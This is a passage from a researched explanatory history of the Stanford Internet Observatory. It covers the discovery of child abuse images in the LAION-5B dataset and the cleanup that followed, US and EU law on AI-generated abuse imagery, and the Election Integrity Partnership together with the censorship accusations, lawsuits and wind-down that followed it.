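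LAION later complained that it heard about the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although SIO had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, because security researchers normally warn the owner of a faulty system first, and LAION could have withdrawn the dataset sooner. But SIO had reported the images to the organisations that could get them removed at source.

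Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B and had since adjusted them to reduce remaining problems. It told The Register that it had disagreed with its partner Runway's decision to release version 1.5. It would not say whether it had known about the CSAM or whether its subset contained any. It also pointed to the filters on its online service, but these don't affect copies of a model that people have downloaded. Lloyd Richardson of C3P told O'Brien and Hadero that those copies can't be taken back.

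Thiel recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless someone had added safeguards. In August 2024 Runway removed the model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets (PetaPixel, *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM*, 2024). This made the original harder to get, but thousands of models derived from it probably already existed.

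### Cleaning the data

LAION-5B was hard to clean because the sites that host datasets keep a public history of changes, and a short list of deleted links would have shown people where to find the images. Thiel had begun the project hoping to clean the dataset, but by the end he thought sites should stop offering it for download.

LAION was able to check for matches without opening any links, because in early 2023 it had computed cryptographic hashes of the original images for a study of data tampering. It compared these hashes with lists from C3P, the IWF and SIO. It then removed the 2,236 matches along with tens of millions of other entries that its filters had marked as suspicious, which hid the matches among them. In August 2024 it released the result as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. One of its two versions also left out most sexually explicit images, and researchers had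 to request access to either.

Re-LAION-5B is clean only of material on the lists that LAION had in July 2024, and its release did not remove such material from other datasets. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that CommonPool, which drew on the same web archive, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) describes a dataset built partly from CommonPool. The researchers ran a sample through PhotoDNA and got some matches, which they thought were probably false because Google's Gemini model had not flagged them. A general-purpose AI model is a weak check on such matches, and SIO's use of C3P was much better.

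Researchers now use the cleaned version. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) took its 19 million images from Re-LAION-5B. But commercial developers have become less open. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that Stability AI named LAION as a source for its early models but described the data for a 2024 model only as varied, partly synthetic and filtered. The filtering may be good, but outsiders cannot repeat Thiel's search without access to the data. LAION suffered for its openness because it drew scrutiny that companies avoided when they published nothing about their data.

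Some safety work has therefore moved from datasets to models. In 2023 Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn suggested that platforms could keep fingerprints of misused models, as they already did for images. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) tries to recognise harmful add-ons to image generators from their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with companies including Stability AI and Hugging Face, sets out precautions for developing, releasing and maintaining models.

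### The CyberTipline

US platforms must report CSAM they become aware of to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which passes the reports to police. In April 2024 Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at SIO published *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, based on interviews with 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police forces and other organisations. The researchers found that officers received far more reports than they could investigate and had trouble telling which might lead to a child in danger. Many reports lacked basic information about the user or the offence. NCMEC needed better software to sort and connect reports, but struggled to match the salaries technology companies paid engineers.

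Constitutional law slowed the work. If NCMEC told platforms what to search for, courts might treat the platforms as agents of the government and their searches as subject to the Fourth Amendment. Police might also need a warrant to look at a reported file if nobody at the platform had opened it before reporting it. SIO recommended that platforms fill in the most useful parts of the report form and put more engineers on child safety, and that Congress fund NCMEC's technical work. In May 2024 the REPORT Act fixed a smaller problem by requiring platforms to keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days. This gave investigators more time but did not reduce the number of weak reports.

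### The law on generated images

Generated images add to this workload and raise a harder legal question, which Pfefferkorn analysed in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024). US law does not protect photographs of abuse as free speech because making them harms a child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on imagery that involved no real child, since that reason did not apply. Prosecutors can still bring charges over an altered image of an identifiable child. For a wholly invented child, they generally have to rely on obscenity law, which requires them to prove more about the image.

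Prosecutors could use the LAION-5B finding to answer *Ashcroft* by arguing that a model's output is not entirely victimless if the model was trained on photographs of abuse. But they would have to connect a particular image to that training data, which Thiel's study could not do.

Obscenity law also has a gap, because the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people may possess obscene material privately at home. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin applied that rule in *United States v. Anderegg* and dismissed a charge of possessing AI-generated images, but allowed charges of producing and distributing them to proceed. The government appealed. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing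 them within 48 hours of a valid request.

These laws deal mainly with images, and it is less clear how they apply to the models that produce them. Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, argued that US statutes probably do not cover a model's weights, because weights are not a "visual depiction". Developers who test their safeguards may commit a crime if a test produces CSAM. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers, including AI developers and child-safety organisations, check whether models can produce CSAM.

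The European Union has gone further and banned some of the tools. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated CSAM. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, introduced the ban, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

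## The election rumour project, the censorship charge and the closure

The project that brought SIO into conflict with Congress lasted only a few months. The idea came from four students whom SIO had funded to volunteer at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect election systems. They approached SIO's leaders in the summer of 2020. Local officials could get CISA's help against hacking, but no agency was responsible for assessing false claims about how to vote. SIO presented a plan to CISA on 9 July. On 26 July, 100 days before the election, it formed the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP) with the University of Washington, Graphika and the Digital Forensic Research Lab.

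*The Long Fuse* (2021), the Election Integrity Partnership's final report, gives this history and describes the project's scope. Analysts looked for false information about voting procedures, attempts to frighten people away from the polls, encouragement to commit fraud, and unsupported claims that the result was illegitimate. They did not cover claims about the candidates themselves.

### How a ticket worked

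The EIP kept a case file, or ticket, for each rumour in Jira, a task-tracking program. A ticket could cover a single post or hundreds of links. On 13 October 2020, for example, a civil society group sent in a Facebook post with well-meant advice about marks on ballots that was wrong for some states. A first analyst, usually a student, answered a standard set of questions, archived the post and found that people were pasting the same text on other platforms. A more experienced analyst then tagged Facebook and Twitter, which let their staff open the ticket and check the post against their rules. A manager added the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that passed information to and from election officials. Another analyst watched the ticket until both platforms had replied, then closed it.

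Many tickets never reached a platform. Analysts were supposed to tag a company only if a post seemed to break its published rules, and they closed tips that were out of scope. They avoided doing their own fact-checking where they could, but they found an outside fact-check for only about 42% of in-scope tickets. Some of the rest concerned threats, which nobody can fact-check, and others concerned misleading accounts of true events. Those cases depended heavily on the analysts' judgement.

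By 19 November the EIP had processed 639 in-scope tickets, 142 of them on election day. About 72% concerned attempts to delegitimise the result. The partners' own analysts opened 79% of the tickets and CIS supplied 16%, mostly from election officials. Outside organisations were tagged in 363 tickets, sometimes only for information, with Twitter tagged in 220 and Facebook in 158.

On 7 December the researchers ran a program that visited 4,832 links from the tickets to see what the platforms had done.

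| Outcome | Share of reported links | What the program could see |
|---|---|---|
| No detectable action | 65% | The post was still up, though the platform might have shown it to fewer people |
| Labelled | 21% | The post was still up with a warning or added information |
| Removed | 13% | The post was gone, but its author might have deleted it |
| Soft-blocked | 1% | Readers had to click past a warning, which the program found only on Twitter |

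If these shares apply to all 4,832 links, about 630 posts or pages had disappeared. Nobody compared them with similar posts the EIP had not reported, so the figures don't show how many would have disappeared anyway.

In *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026), DiResta wrote that the content platforms removed was almost entirely threats of violence, phishing and fake official accounts. The final report does not quite support this. Those categories had high removal rates, but platforms also removed about half of the links with unfounded claims about rejected ballots.

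SIO led the Virality Project, which tracked rumours about COVID-19 vaccines for several months in 2021 and published regular briefings. Its main purpose, according to DiResta, was to tell health officials which claims were spreading so that they could respond publicly, and it sent few tickets to platforms. The EIP ran again for the 2022 midterms.

### The censorship charge

After Musk bought Twitter, he gave selected writers access to internal documents, which they published as the Twitter Files. In March 2023, two of the writers, Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger, told a House subcommittee investigating the "weaponization" of the federal government that government agencies, universities and platforms had formed a "censorship industrial complex". The subcommittee made the case against the EIP at length in a report that November. The House Judiciary Committee also released the ticket data.

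The First Amendment restricts the government, not universities, but the critics' best argument is that if officials may not pressure a platform to remove lawful speech, they should not be able to have a university do it for them. The EIP's own report gave critics some support by describing the limits on federal agencies as "a critical gap for non-governmental entities to fill".

Critics also cited an email of 31 July 2020 in which Graham Brookie, who ran the Digital Forensic Research Lab, wrote that the partners had just set up the EIP "at the request of DHS/CISA" (DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department). Taibbi (2023), in *Big Brother Is Flagging You*, contrasted this with an earlier assurance that CISA had not founded, funded or controlled the project.

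The records confirm that CISA was closely involved at the start. The students worked there, and SIO's leaders consulted the agency before forming the coalition. Brookie's email is one partner's description and may have overstated CISA's part, but the critics were right that the agency was more than a bystander. That doesn't mean CISA directed the work. An appointee of President Trump ran the agency in 2020, and the Election Integrity Partnership later said that Trump administration lawyers had approved the relationship. This makes a federal plot against Trump less likely, although it doesn't settle whether the relationship was legal.

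The same statement said that CISA sent the EIP no examples of misinformation, and that the EIP reported nothing to platforms on the agency's behalf. But CISA could see at least some of the EIP's work. The Washington Examiner's *Stanford researcher minimized DHS role for 2020 election ‘censorship’ group* described a ticket about a tweet on mail-in ballots in Georgia, whose listed recipients included Twitter and CISA's foreign influence task force. Twitter later took the tweet down. Sharing a ticket with CISA does not mean the EIP was acting on its orders, but a platform employee who saw a federal office on the list might reasonably have taken the request more seriously.

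The researchers also received government money, mostly after the 2020 project had ended. Philanthropic grants paid for most of the EIP's operations. In August 2021 the National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to a team from the University of Washington and Stanford to study rapid responses to disinformation. The EIP denied that the grant was a reward for censorship, and the timing alone is poor evidence that it was.

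The subcommittee's report also quoted tickets in which analysts recommended that platforms remove or label posts. These tickets are a fair objection to describing the EIP as a project that only watched and published. Its defenders reply that the companies made the decisions, and the lack of detectable action on 65% of the reported links supports them. In one ticket, according to DiResta, Facebook had labelled the post hours before the EIP reported it. Still, the EIP had set out to get some posts labelled or removed, and platforms did label or remove a third of the links it reported.

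### Was the selection partisan?

RealClearInvestigations' *How the Federal Private Speech Police Operated in Election 2020* (2023) examined nearly 400 tickets and alleged that they focused mainly on the right. The EIP did not dispute that most of the rumours it studied came from the right, but said that most rumours were spreading there. Its analysis of Twitter found that right-leaning accounts received 17.8 million retweets in the incidents it examined, compared with 1.9 million for left-leaning accounts. Many of the left-leaning accounts' tweets were attempts to correct the claims.

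These figures do not fully answer the charge, because analysts had chosen the incidents. The final report acknowledges that the tickets reflected the interests of the people who filed them and that the team prioritized swing states. A partisan analyst could have produced a similar imbalance by looking harder at one side. But the sitting president was claiming that the election was being stolen, so an even split would have been surprising.

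The EIP invited both national party committees to send tips. The Republicans did not reply. The Democrats sent four reports, which led to two referrals about Facebook advertisements, one of which Facebook had already disabled. The EIP also contacted the Democratic committee about party affiliates sharing the wrong deadlines for requesting postal ballots. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sent a tip about threatening emails sent in the name of the Proud Boys, a far-right group. The EIP's analysis cleared Trump's supporters by helping to expose the emails as a hoax, which US officials then traced to Iran.

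### True stories about vaccines

Taibbi made his most damaging accusation against the Virality Project in March 2023, when he published an email to Twitter from the project's staff. The email listed true stories that might fuel vaccine hesitancy, including accounts of side effects, among the kinds of vaccine misinformation Twitter might see. SIO replied that the project had never asked platforms to remove posts about side effects.

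Tracking true stories that were frightening people made sense, because health officials need to know about them. Listing them for a platform as misinformation was a mistake, whatever the staff intended, because it invited the company to treat accurate speech as a violation. The email does not show that Twitter removed any true post as a result, and Taibbi would need that evidence to support his broader claim of a scheme to censor such stories.

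### Where "22 million tweets" came from

The accusation grew much larger when critics said the EIP had censored 22 million tweets. DiResta traces the claim to Mike Benz, a former State Department official whose blog became a source for the EIP's critics. The number comes from a table in the final report. The researchers had collected 859 million tweets containing common election words such as "vote" and "ballots". After the election, they picked 153 rumours and counted the tweets related to each.

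The total was 21,897,364 tweets. About 5.9 million were tweets recorded in tickets and their retweets, quotations and replies, and 1.1 million contained links from the tickets. The other 14.9 million, or 68%, came from keyword searches. The count therefore includes tweets that repeated, disputed or corrected a rumour. The EIP did not send these tweets to Twitter. The researchers saved them as people posted them, so the count does not show whether Twitter later removed any. The 4,832 links in the tickets are a much better measure of what the EIP could have reported.

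### The State Department files

On 21 August 2026 Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, released documents about the Global Engagement Center (GEC), a State Department office that countered foreign propaganda until the government closed it. Rogers said the documents proved "censorship-by-proxy", and argued that the GEC could not lawfully target Americans' speech and had used the EIP to do so.

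DiResta (2026), in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*, replied that the tickets had been public since 2023. DiResta helped lead the EIP, had been a defendant in a lawsuit over it and lost a job after the accusations, but many of the points in the reply are easy to check against the released tickets. The GEC filed 15 tickets. Thirteen named a foreign state outlet or proxy, such as Russia's RT and Sputnik, and the EIP raised nine with technology companies. The subcommittee had called the GEC one of the most frequently tagged organisations, but a chart in the final report shows it was tagged on about 2.5% of tickets.

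Rogers's best example was a ticket about leaked Zoom calls between left-wing activists and federal employees. The GEC analyst who filed it had been looking for foreign amplification and wrote that possible links to Americans prevented further investigation. DiResta points out that three days later the same analyst reported that Sputnik was spreading the story. That supports the view that the analyst's purpose was to track foreign activity. Rogers still had a point, because an official who had reached the limit of the office's authority passed domestic posts to a private group that could investigate further. The ticket doesn't show a request to remove the posts.

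Rogers also cited nearly half a million tweets about the calls. The exact figure, 475,581, comes from one row of the same post-election count as the 22 million.

### Murthy and the consent decree

The accusations reached the courts in two Louisiana cases, both before Judge Terry Doughty. In the first, Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued federal officials for pressuring platforms to remove posts. SIO was not a party, but Doughty's injunction of 4 July 2023 restricted officials from working with it and the EIP. The Fifth Circuit appeals court removed that restriction but upheld much of the rest of the injunction.

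In June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision by six votes to three. The majority found that the plaintiffs lacked standing for an injunction because they had not shown that they were likely to suffer future harm traceable to the officials. This was partly because platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had often begun doing so before officials contacted them. The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

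After Trump returned to office, he endorsed the accusation of censorship in an executive order, which left the government little reason to contest the plaintiffs' story. The parties signed a settlement in March 2026. The *Consent Decree* in the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana binds the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and CISA for ten years. They may not threaten to punish platforms to get protected speech removed, or direct moderation decisions. They may still give platforms information that the companies are free to ignore.

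The decree is much narrower than some descriptions of it. It protects only posts by the remaining plaintiffs (Jill Hines, Jim Hoft, Aaron Kheriaty and officials of the two states), and only on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. It contains no admission that the accusations were true, and it places no duties on Stanford.

### Hines v. Stamos

Hines, a health activist, and Hoft, who runs the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit, had also sued the researchers directly in May 2023. America First Legal, a group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, represented the plaintiffs. The defendants included Stamos, DiResta, Stanford and the other EIP partners. Doughty allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence on whether the court had jurisdiction, so this case tested the censorship theory against internal records.

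The search found one ticket that included Hines's material. On 8 September 2020 the Democratic National Committee sent the EIP more than 200 pages and posts, including a post in which Hines urged followers to lobby for an end to the COVID-19 emergency. Facebook took action against Hines's page a day later, and Hines argued that the timing showed a connection. But an EIP analyst had marked the material out of scope, and Facebook took no action on that post. In the ruling, quoted in Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026), Doughty wrote that "no one placed anything on Facebook's radar."

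Hoft had a stronger basis for complaint, because 19 tickets contained Gateway Pundit material and the EIP had reported some of it. According to DiResta's account of the ruling, platforms sometimes reviewed these posts and declined to act. Twitter suspended Hoft's account in February 2021, months after the EIP had stopped monitoring, and nothing in the records connected the EIP to the suspension.

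Doughty dismissed the case on 1 July 2026 for lack of standing and jurisdiction. Only Hines appealed, and the Fifth Circuit affirmed the dismissal on 24 November. The judges wrote, "Discovery revealed no communication between the EIP and Facebook about Hines," according to DiResta's *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026). Hines's lawyers suggested that Slack or Zoom messages might contain the missing evidence, but had never asked for those messages in the lower court.

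These rulings are strong evidence that the EIP did not cause the restrictions on Hines. They also seriously weaken the claim of mass censorship, since the plaintiffs had three years to find an example that supported it. But DiResta goes too far in writing that the theory "has lost in every court that has examined the evidence". The Fifth Circuit accepted part of the case against federal officials in 2023, although the Supreme Court later reversed that decision. A ruling on standing also leaves the First Amendment question open. If a platform removed someone's post because of an EIP referral, that person would have a better claim to standing, but would still have to show that the government was responsible for a private university's actions.

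### The wind-down

SIO closed long before the court cases ended. In a June 2023 interview released by the House Judiciary Committee, Stamos told congressional investigators that critics had "grossly mischaracterized" both rumour projects. He stepped down as director that November. In June 2024 Stanford let DiResta's contract expire and told some of the remaining staff to look for other jobs.

Stanford denied that it was dismantling SIO because of outside pressure. It said the founding grants were running out and parts of the work would continue, but also warned that lawsuits and congressional investigations were discouraging legitimate research. DiResta blames a combination of lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure for the closure. The university spent millions of dollars on the legal defence, for which DiResta thanks it, but did little to rebut the accusations in public.

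DiResta's book *Invisible Rulers*, published the same month the contract ended, describes how influencers and politicians turn rumours into accepted beliefs, with the campaign against SIO as an example. DiResta said in July 2026 that the paperback, due that August, would explain why Stanford avoided a public fight. The book is a participant's account, and Stanford has not published the internal discussions that would confirm or refute it.

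Expiring grants and political pressure are compatible explanations. The expiring grants explain why Stanford had to make a decision in 2024, but not why it didn't replace the money for a group whose research was still in demand. Political pressure was probably part of the reason, because a donor or dean considering another five years of support would have had to expect more subpoenas and legal bills. Nobody has shown how much each factor mattered.

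Hancock took over the child-safety research. The University of Washington continued to study election rumours in 2024 without SIO, and DiResta moved to Georgetown University. On 26 August 2026, five days after Rogers released the GEC files, a State Department contractor advertised for an analyst to investigate foreign influence campaigns and work with universities.
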